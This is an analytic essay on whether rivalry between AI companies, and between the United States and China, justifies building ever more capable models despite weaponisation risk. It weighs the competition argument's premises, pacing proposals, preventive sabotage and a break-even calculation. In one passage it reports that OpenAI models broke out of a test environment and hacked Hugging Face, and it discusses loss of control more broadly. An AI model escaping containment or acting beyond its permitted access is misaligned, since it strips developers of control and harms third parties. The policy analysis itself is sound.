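# Weaponised AI and whether competition justifies pushing the frontier

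## What the dispute is about

The competition argument in AI development holds that a company or country should keep building more capable AI models, even though people may turn them into weapons, because a rival would otherwise build them first. Executives and officials apply it both to the commercial rivalry among a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to the national rivalry between the United States and China. Some critics answer that racing itself makes the weapons likely. Others answer that AI development is not a race because it has no finish line.

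By late 2026, the developers were saying both that the technology was dangerous and that they had to keep building it. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) reported OpenAI's August announcement that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its coming model Astra. Some weeks after that report, the company formally rated the model Critical. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They want rules that bind every developer, so that the cautious ones do not fall behind. OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part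 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), favours a slower pace but calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023, but newer models have since passed it. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, answer chemistry questions and draft letters. The skills that make a model useful also serve an attacker, so developers can build a weapon without intending to. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes writing a program that breaks into a computer as just coding aimed at someone else's systems.

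Weaponisation means that a state, group or individual uses an AI system to attack or to build the means of attack. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point to the war in Ukraine, where both armies fly drones that can pick out and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. Misuse is a narrower term for harmful use of a model by someone its developer did not intend to help, such as a criminal who gets a public chatbot to write the code for an extortion attack on a hospital. If a developer willingly sells a model to an army, the army's use of it in attacks is weaponisation but not misuse.

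Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices can complete some step in growing a dangerous virus with textbooks and a search engine, and that 25 of 100 can when they also have a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, because 10 would have succeeded without the model. Developers often lack such a figure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Being unable to rule out such help is a reason for caution, but it is a weaker finding than measured uplift.

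Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others by publication, copying, theft or independent work. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama is an example, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built versions of its R1 model on it. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer watch what people do with them or take them back.

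### From a capable model to a weapon

A state can adopt the model. The US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, has ordered the integration of AI into a variety of military systems, and other governments can give the same order to their own suppliers. The filters that developers put on public chatbots matter little here, because the developer has chosen to serve this customer. Law, military doctrine and the terms of the contract limit the harm instead.

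An outsider can misuse a model through the developer's service. Bengio and colleagues cite companies' security analyses indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The developer has the most control over this route. It can train the model to refuse, scan requests for signs of an attack, close accounts, or withhold the model from the public. Anthropic has delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

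Someone can also steal or copy the model. A thief who takes the weights has the whole model and can use it without the developer's oversight, which is why Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive weights in restricted computing environments. Copying by distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the same ability. This takes a great many questions but no break-in. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. ChinaTalk adds a later campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, directed at software engineering and long tasks. These counts call for some caution because Anthropic is the injured party and favours tighter controls on China. A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original, and the copier does not have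 to reproduce the original's safeguards.

In the slowest route, some months or years after a frontier model appears, another developer matches part of its ability and publishes the weights. Anyone can then download the new model and remove its refusals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that safety advocates have long raised this danger. An attacker needs only a model good enough for the job. If a model can break into a regional water company, it can keep doing so until the company improves its defences, however far the frontier has moved.

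A developer's refusals and monitoring therefore cover only part of the problem, and security against theft covers another part. The main protection against the late copy is time for defenders to repair software, screen orders for dangerous DNA or train staff. A leader who moves faster brings the late copy forward and shortens that time, unless rivals would have reached the same point just as soon without the leader's help.

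### Misuse and loss of control

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. No criminal or government had asked for the attack. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. The Hugging Face attack was a limited case, since OpenAI regained control. Loss of control differs from all the routes above, in which a person uses the model to do harm deliberately. Bengio and colleagues classify cyber and biological attacks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction.

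The remedies differ too. Amodei writes that misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them, whereas loss of control depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Solving one problem does not necessarily solve the other, since a perfectly obedient model would end the fear of losing control but would also be the ideal tool for a hostile army.

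Misuse and loss of control share a cause, since the skill that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face would help a criminal just as much. Public argument therefore tends to conflate them, so readers have to check which danger a warning concerns. In September, Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) why he had come to favour slowing down. He listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but the two developments that had changed his mind were the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors, both of which chiefly concern control. His essay is good evidence that a leading developer fears losing control of its models, but much weaker evidence of how much those models help terrorists.

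The strength of the competition argument also depends on which of the two dangers is at issue. Building a powerful model first matters a good deal if the danger is that a hostile government will use one, but it offers no protection if nobody can control the model. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) presses this point against Amodei, asking why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to overwhelm every other source of national power.

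### The four premises

Set out in order, the competition argument runs as follows.

1. Rivals will reach the capability anyway.
2. Arriving first gives an advantage that matters and lasts.
3. The leader will use or guard the capability better than the rival would.
4. The risk added by going faster is smaller than the risk of being behind.

The conclusion is that the leader should keep building more capable models despite the danger. Public figures usually assert one premise and leave the others unstated. Amodei assumes the first when he describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered the call for a slowdown with the second, "whoever wins AI wins". Vice President Vance relied on the third when he warned that a pause might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated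 A.I." Hegseth stated the fourth outright when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well what an AI system does matches what people want from it.

The first two premises are hard to satisfy together. If rivals can acquire a capability quickly, they will have it whatever the leader does, and the leader's advantage will be brief. If the capability is hard to reproduce, the lead (the time by which one developer or country has it before the rest) may be long, but the leader has less reason to fear that a rival will soon have it. The argument needs a case where rivals would develop the capability on their own but a lead of some months still matters a great deal. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. A small lead might then widen into a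 decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Arbel and Tokson accept that this might produce a durable lead, but they doubt that the gains would compound fast enough.

The word "anyway" in the first premise also leaves the timing unstated. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American work. If that is roughly right, when the rival arrives depends partly on how fast the leader moves.

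The third premise has some force when an American company compares itself with the Chinese state, but much less when Anthropic compares itself with OpenAI. Even if the United States ought to stay ahead, that doesn't settle what any one company should do, because the country could stay ahead while one of its leading companies paused for a year. A Chinese official could state premises one, two and four unchanged and would reverse only the third.

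The argument also has a strong and a weak form. Hegseth makes the strong one, that speed is the safer choice. The heads of the companies defend the weak one. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Altman told the UN Security Council in September that companies should not accept excessive risks simply to stay ahead. Amodei would slow down, provided that the slowdown does "not allow Beijing to overtake the US", in the words of The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Evidence that refutes the strong form may not refute the weak one.

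Competition is only one of Amodei's reasons for continuing to push the frontier. He also cites the benefits of AI and believes that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi therefore wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his case depends entirely on competition; otherwise, the other two reasons have to justify the risk by themselves, and Zvi thinks Amodei asserts his belief in safety more than he argues for it.

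### The two objections

One objection is that racing itself raises the risk. A developer in a hurry tests less and guards its weights less well, and each advance gives rivals something to copy. Rival governments may also mistake a defensive programme for an offensive one and speed up their own, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. In the worst case, a state that expects to lose the race attacks first with the weapons it already has. This objection mainly challenges the fourth premise, but it also weakens the third, because a leader that cuts corners to stay ahead cannot claim to be the better guardian.

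The other objection is that AI development is not a race. Arbel and Tokson argue that it has no finish line or winner, only a continuing competition in which leads are temporary and knowledge leaks. This challenges the second premise, but it does not show that a country can safely stop. Bauschard, who shares much of the doubt, grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

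Arbel and Tokson argue that one can hold both objections, that the race does not exist and that it is dangerous, because believing in a race is enough to create the danger. If two governments each think they are in a race, they will spend, hurry and take risks as though they were, and each will take the other's haste as proof that the race is real.

Measurements of how far one country's models trail another's are relevant to the first and second premises, and the history of earlier arms races is relevant to the second and fourth. The conduct of companies under commercial pressure is relevant to the third. Evidence on the fourth also comes from tests of uplift, recorded attacks, mathematical models of how competitors would act under stated assumptions, and experiments in which people or AI systems play out a race or a crisis.

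## The case that competition justifies pushing ahead, and its critics

The Trump administration has made the competition argument official American policy. In *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so American companies must be free to move quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" as a sign of how firmly people now believe in a race with China. The White House also asked for frontier models to be tested for national-security dangers and for research into controlling AI, but it did not estimate how much danger the extra speed would add.

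Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment comes from the AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Most of the strategy concerns how fast the armed forces adopt models that companies have already built. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He counts testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

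The claim has some logic for adoption. An army with outdated software may lose to one with newer software, and it can usually withdraw a program that misbehaves. But Hegseth doesn't quantify either risk, and his reasoning doesn't show that a company should train a more dangerous model than the ones it already has. Adoption affects the frontier indirectly, because a customer who insists on the latest model within a month rewards the developers who release fastest. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon measures success by the rate of adoption when it should measure reliability. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* questioned a more basic assumption of American strategy, that a technological lead turns into a military one.

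President Trump's own memorandum on AI and national security sets a stricter standard. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, military AI must be reliable, robust, controllable and steerable to the commander's intent, and suppliers must accept this as a contract term. The two documents are compatible, but a 30-day deadline leaves little time to check that a new model meets the standard.

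### A lead as a margin of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. According to *The Leopold Model*, he thought that AI systems might be able to speed up AI research by 2027, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could follow within one to a few years. In such a period, a lead of a few months could decide a great deal.

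Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lead partly for the sake of safety. He argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" some of its lead by doing extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment, while a country level with its rival would have no time to spare. Washington could then use its position to set up an international safety regime.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of rapid AI progress looks better now than it did in 2024. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. But Aschenbrenner's strategy could still be wrong even if he is right about the speed. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm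 and overthrow the Chinese regime without unacceptable harm. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. And Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would want to give up some of its lead to make AI safer, whereas Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the current administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

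In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei does propose to give some of it up, and sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its competitors.
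2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments would have to support it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify that the other side complies.

He dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

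In the same essay, Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Bauschard quotes his two reasons. Projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In his view, democracies may therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim of keeping the lead "as large as possible" to give "breathing room". To protect that lead, he would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

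The two halves are compatible as a plan for the democracies alone. Chip controls can widen the lead without anyone in America speeding up, and the companies can use the extra time for safety work. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, so Amodei's rule would currently allow a slowdown of about half a year, but he hopes for one or two years. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work. That would just cover the shorter slowdown he hopes for, but a slowdown would not stop them from following, because they could still learn from the models that American companies have already released.

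Amodei wants to slow AI development globally while denying China the means to catch up, but these aims are hard to reconcile because global pacing, as he acknowledges, requires Chinese cooperation. Beijing took the rest of his essay as a threat. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". An editorial and a press conference are weak evidence of what negotiators would accept, and Amodei applauded the steps the White House took in September towards an incident hotline with China. Still, pursuing both aims would mean asking China to accept permanent second place.

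Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's fear of losing control of AI and his assumption that China's AI would obey Beijing. This criticism is only partly right, because Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead is that Chinese developers might lose control of their AI. The criticism does apply to his fear of military domination, which requires AI that is both immensely powerful and obedient.

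Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks what the lead is supposed to be in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. He gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons through their software while American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. That gap would matter a good deal, whereas a higher place on a general ranking of models might not matter at all. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained crews. Amodei needs to explain how an advantage in models becomes an advantage in war, but in the passage Bauschard quotes he only gives drones as an example.

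### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, examined a version of this argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked that a person has a special responsibility for what he does himself, and can't treat his own convictions as one more item to weigh.

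AI developers who use the argument mostly rely on results. On those terms, it works if the replacement would produce the same thing, at the same time, with the same dangers, whether or not the first developer had taken part. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell kitchen knives in a street with ten other knife shops prevents no stabbings. The argument is even stronger if the replacement would be worse, as in George's case, and the competition argument's third premise is that rivals would be worse.

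Few frontier models meet those conditions. If a replacement comes a year later, the outcome is different because defenders have had a year to prepare. The replacement is also incomplete. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, some of its staff and customers would go to OpenAI or Google, but its research would not all reappear there at once. A new competitor usually adds to the total effort instead of replacing someone else's.

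The excuse that a rival "would have built it anyway" is weakest when the developer's own work speeds up the rival. Suppose American companies reach some dangerous capability in January 2027. By ChinaTalk's figures, a Chinese developer that can follow their work would reach it around August 2027, and one that has to work alone would reach it around March 2028. The Chinese developer would have built it anyway, but the American work let it do so seven months sooner. But this estimate covers the whole American industry. If a single company dropped out, the Chinese date would change by less, because Chinese developers could follow its competitors instead.

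Each of five companies can truthfully say that the other four would carry on without it, yet if all five stopped, much of the work would stop. That argument is therefore at least as much a reason to seek an agreement as a reason to build, and a company that relies on it should say what agreement it would sign.

Whether others would build the technology anyway also affects the benefits that a company can claim. Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". These are alternatives, and a company cannot count both at full weight. If others will build the technology, most of the benefits will come anyway, though perhaps later or on worse terms. If nobody else will, the benefits are at stake, but the competition argument loses its first premise, that someone else would build it.

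In the second essay, Amodei's defence of Anthropic goes further than replaceability, arguing that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", the company publishes its safety techniques and attracts staff who care about them, which pushes competitors to do the same. His evidence comes mainly from recruiting. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices decided the matter, and says that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party describing his own influence, and he concedes the main drawback, that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

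Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk therefore depends on whether the good practices it spreads outweigh the speed it adds, and Amodei doesn't quantify either. Zvi thinks the trade is a bad one because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the method still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, spreading good practices is a stronger reason to be in the industry than to lead it.

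### Critics who accept that rivals exist

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is against the racer's own interest. By AGI they mean AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They think racing would bring a much higher risk of catastrophe than its supporters allow, and a smaller benefit, since espionage could soon wipe out the winner's advantage. They prefer cooperation between states, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence.

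*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* develops the same argument, but the two men are among its three authors, so the papers are not independent support for each other. It accepts that the United States and China are rivals, but argues that a country that races may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. It considers the third risk new because in earlier arms races the weapon itself could not win.

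Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes loss of control more likely because it is quicker to build AGI without regard for safety. Haste leaves less time for alignment research and takes people away from it. Secrecy makes public debate harder, and hostility stops the two countries from working together on safety. Another problem is the "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers each judge whether a step is safe and the least cautious one decides for everybody. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

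That count also supports the case for pushing ahead. If reckless projects are so common, a careful developer that drops out leaves the frontier to them, which is what Amodei fears. The paper's case against racing is strongest where only two or three developers are near the frontier and each watches the others. It is an argument about incentives, and the paper does not measure how much time or staff competition takes from safety work.

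Their main proposal is that countries share what they learn about alignment. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even a hostile government has reason to accept the help. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. The comparison fits accidents, but shared methods of control do not protect against a government that deliberately attacks with a well-controlled model.

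### Sabotage and preventive war

A rival that expects to lose a race can try to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival lasting dominance, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, as a last resort, striking data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat will deter everyone from bidding for dominance. They also warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control".

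Bauschard discusses a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. Amodei wants a large lead to provide breathing room, but Beijing could see that lead as a reason to act while it still can.

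Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about a deliberate war than their title suggests. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, that cyberattacks might fail to stop a determined programme, and that neither country would lightly bomb a nuclear-armed rival. They think the danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry that mistrust over AI could help turn a crisis into a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

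If sabotage is easy and effective, no lead is secure, which weakens the second premise of the competition argument. If it isn't, a leader has less to fear from hackers, but a desperate rival's remaining options are more violent.

The belief that the winner of the AI race will rule the world also raises the danger of war, because it gives the loser as strong a reason to fight as it gives either side to race. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, China could not dominate the United States by taking the lead, and it would have less reason to strike first if the United States were ahead.

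### What the advocates answer

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving. According to KPBS, he called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush small companies and leave the market to Anthropic and a few others. That is a serious objection to certain regulations, but it doesn't settle whether racing is dangerous, since a company may profit from a warning that is true.

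Other replies concern how safe the American lead is. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, a lead of about one to two years, which would leave room for safety rules. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* answers that the Chinese government has an extraordinary record of redirecting capital once it sees a strategic opportunity. This also counts against critics who are reassured that China does not yet seem to be racing, because the lead may shrink quickly once China starts. But an American sprint is one of the things most likely to make it do so.

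In a paper with two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues for leadership in AI but not for haste. It says democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules for AI. It also says that they already have a substantial advantage in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid helping China catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restraining its Chinese competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. If chip controls can preserve the lead, the need to lead is no longer a reason to train the next model sooner.

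### A break-even calculation

A small calculation shows where the two sides part company. All of its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Let r be the risk of a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over AI, and count that catastrophe as a loss of 1. Let q be the chance that the preferred side leads if there is no catastrophe, and let L be the loss if the rival leads. An L of 0.25 means that a rival's lead would be a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. A lead by the preferred side counts as no loss at all. Then:

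expected loss = r + (1 − r)(1 − q)L

The first term is the catastrophe. The second covers the case in which the world escapes the catastrophe but the rival leads. Suppose that racing raises r from 5% to 10% and q from 60% to 80%:

- restraint: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 × L = 0.05 + 0.38L
- racing: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 × L = 0.10 + 0.18L

Racing gives the smaller loss only if 0.20L exceeds 0.05, which means L must be above 0.25. If L is 0.1, restraint is better, with a loss of 0.088 compared with 0.118 for racing. If L is 0.5, racing is better, with a loss of 0.19 compared with 0.24 for restraint. The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change.

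| Assumption | r, restraint to racing | q, restraint to racing | Racing pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% to 10% | 60% to 80% | 0.25 |
| Racing adds little danger | 5% to 6% | 60% to 80% | 0.05 |
| Racing adds more danger | 5% to 15% | 60% to 80% | 0.48 |
| Racing improves the odds of leading by less | 5% to 10% | 60% to 70% | 0.45 |
| The rival speeds up too and cancels the gain | 5% to 10% | 60% to 60% | 2.5 |

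Hegseth's position resembles the row in which racing adds little danger, whereas Rendall and colleagues would expect a larger increase in r. Aschenbrenner disputes that racing raises r at all. If a lead makes better safety work possible, racing could result in a lower r than restraint would, and it would then be the better choice whatever the value of L.

The dispute over q is partly about the American lead and partly about how China would respond. A large lead in computing power means that q is already high without racing, so there is less to gain from it. If China responds by racing too, the gain may vanish while the added danger remains. The threshold of 2.5 means that a Chinese lead would have to be 2.5 times as bad as the catastrophe to justify racing. Only someone who thinks permanent tyranny is much worse than human extinction could accept that.

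L is the hardest term to estimate because people include different things in it. Amodei includes the chance that Chinese developers lose control of their own models. If a Chinese lead brought an extra 20% chance of catastrophe, L would be 0.2 before counting any military threat. Bauschard's questions suggest a lower L, since a narrow lead on a few tests might do almost no harm. The formula also treats the preferred side's lead as harmless. If an American monopoly could produce a dictator, L should be roughly how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one.

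If the rival is OpenAI and the preferred side is Anthropic, L has to be far smaller, because few people would call an OpenAI lead a quarter as bad as a catastrophe. If L is 0.02 and racing still raises q from 60% to 80%, racing is justified only if it adds less than about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

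## The case that AI is not a race, and the replies

Any estimate of what racing gains assumes that somebody can get ahead and stay there, which critics of the race metaphor doubt. In October 2026 the director of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, argued in Mint that a contest is a race only if there is a definite finish line, the first to cross it gets a large reward, and those who finish later cannot have the same reward.

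The contest to land people on the Moon met all three. Everyone could see when the Americans had done it, the prestige was enormous, and no later landing could be the first. In its AI Action Plan, the White House calls on the country to win the AI race as it won the space race.

### The three conditions

AGI is usually named as the finish line, but few of the people who want to reach it can say exactly what it is, and American officials do not agree that it is the goal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, who said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Sacks is describing market share, which may be very valuable, but no country can win it permanently because customers can switch suppliers.

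AI comes closest to meeting the second condition. The Mint columnist thinks it fails here too, because lesser models will satisfy most people. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the companies behind past innovations such as railways, airlines and the internet kept only 2% of the value and users got the rest. But 2% of an enormous sum is still a large reward, and the figure doesn't measure what an army gains from having a weapon first.

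The comparison with a race looks weakest on the third condition. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks who won the "races" for electricity, cars and computers. Edison, Benz and Ford grew rich, but the balance of power between countries barely changed, and every developed country now has all three technologies. China's main economic planning body has likewise compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, according to Transformer.

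### Arbel and Tokson's four steps

Arbel and Tokson first argue that military competition over AI has no finish line, because armies will keep adding dangerous AI capabilities for as long as they compete. Whoever leads this year therefore has to keep competing to lead next year.

The second step in their argument is that knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Competitors had learned where to put their effort without stealing anything. Knowledge leaks in both directions, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

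The third step concerns money. Some products have network effects, meaning they become more useful as more people use them. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, so the first company to sign up a whole town is hard to dislodge, but a chatbot works just as well if other people use a different one. Arbel and Tokson cite a Google engineer's internal memo, "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". They admit there are strong arguments on both sides, since a company might still keep its customers by being cheaper or more reliable.

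If leads are temporary, a country can make its lead permanent only by disabling its rival while it is still ahead. It could conquer the rival, destroy its capacity for AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation until it submits. Arbel and Tokson argue that anyone who promises a lasting victory is promising a war of domination against a country at peace, and should tell the public so. They don't accuse policymakers of planning such a war. It might fail anyway, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

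The last step of Arbel and Tokson's argument leaves out a more modest reason to compete. A country may want to lead only so that nobody can dominate it, which is how Amodei puts his case. This reason holds even if the race has no finish line, as long as a rival's lead would be dangerous while it lasted. Arbel and Tokson partly accept this, since they think an American lead is worth having and would protect it with investment in chip design, data centres and power generation. But they reject the idea that the value of a lead exempts AI from the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines and toxic chemicals.

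### Leads that lasted

Arbel and Tokson themselves raise the best counterexamples: extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits on computer chips, and stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. The leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson answer that those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. Advances in AI, by contrast, spread through published papers, access to the models and the hiring of competitors' researchers.

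That is a good answer for algorithms but a weaker one for AI as a whole, because developers train frontier models on chips made with EUV machines. A country that can neither buy nor build those machines has a lasting disadvantage, however quickly the papers circulate. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 shifted the contest from hardware towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate for themselves. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that progress in algorithms has depended on ever more computing power.

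The United States has led in stealth aircraft for decades without coming to dominate its rivals, so even a long-lasting lead can make very little strategic difference.

### When a lead is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which requires an advantage large enough for "complete world domination".

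Alexander compares two weapons to explain why most leads fall short of that. When the United States built the nuclear bomb, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, because there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. Its stealth bomber, by contrast, was only slightly better than the planes its enemies had. Alexander thinks AI is usually like the bomber, since a developer two years behind has a weaker model rather than none.

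That seems right for models in general, but a particular ability can be closer to all or nothing. If one country's model can find the flaw that opens a rival's air-defence network and a second country's slightly weaker model can't, only the first country can make that attack. It keeps this advantage until the second country's model improves or the defenders repair the flaw.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that any such advantage would last. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he says Chinese developers are behind the Americans, but not by years, and would probably reach superintelligence soon after them. Unless the advantage was immediately decisive, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

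Sam Roggeveen, who runs the Australian institute's international security programme, thinks Wang has the Cold War in mind. It would have mattered a great deal if Germany had built the bomb first in the Second World War, because the fighting had already begun. Coming second or even fourth made less difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen therefore thinks that whether AI is a race depends partly on politics. A government that believes it is fighting for survival has more reason to treat a short lead as decisive than one in a long contest for influence.

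*Nuclear fallacy*, another Lowy Institute article, takes the opposite view. It describes an almost endless monopoly for the winner, which gives each government a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. This supports the claim that a race exists, but is hardly a reason to join it. The article calls the present situation a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear each other more.

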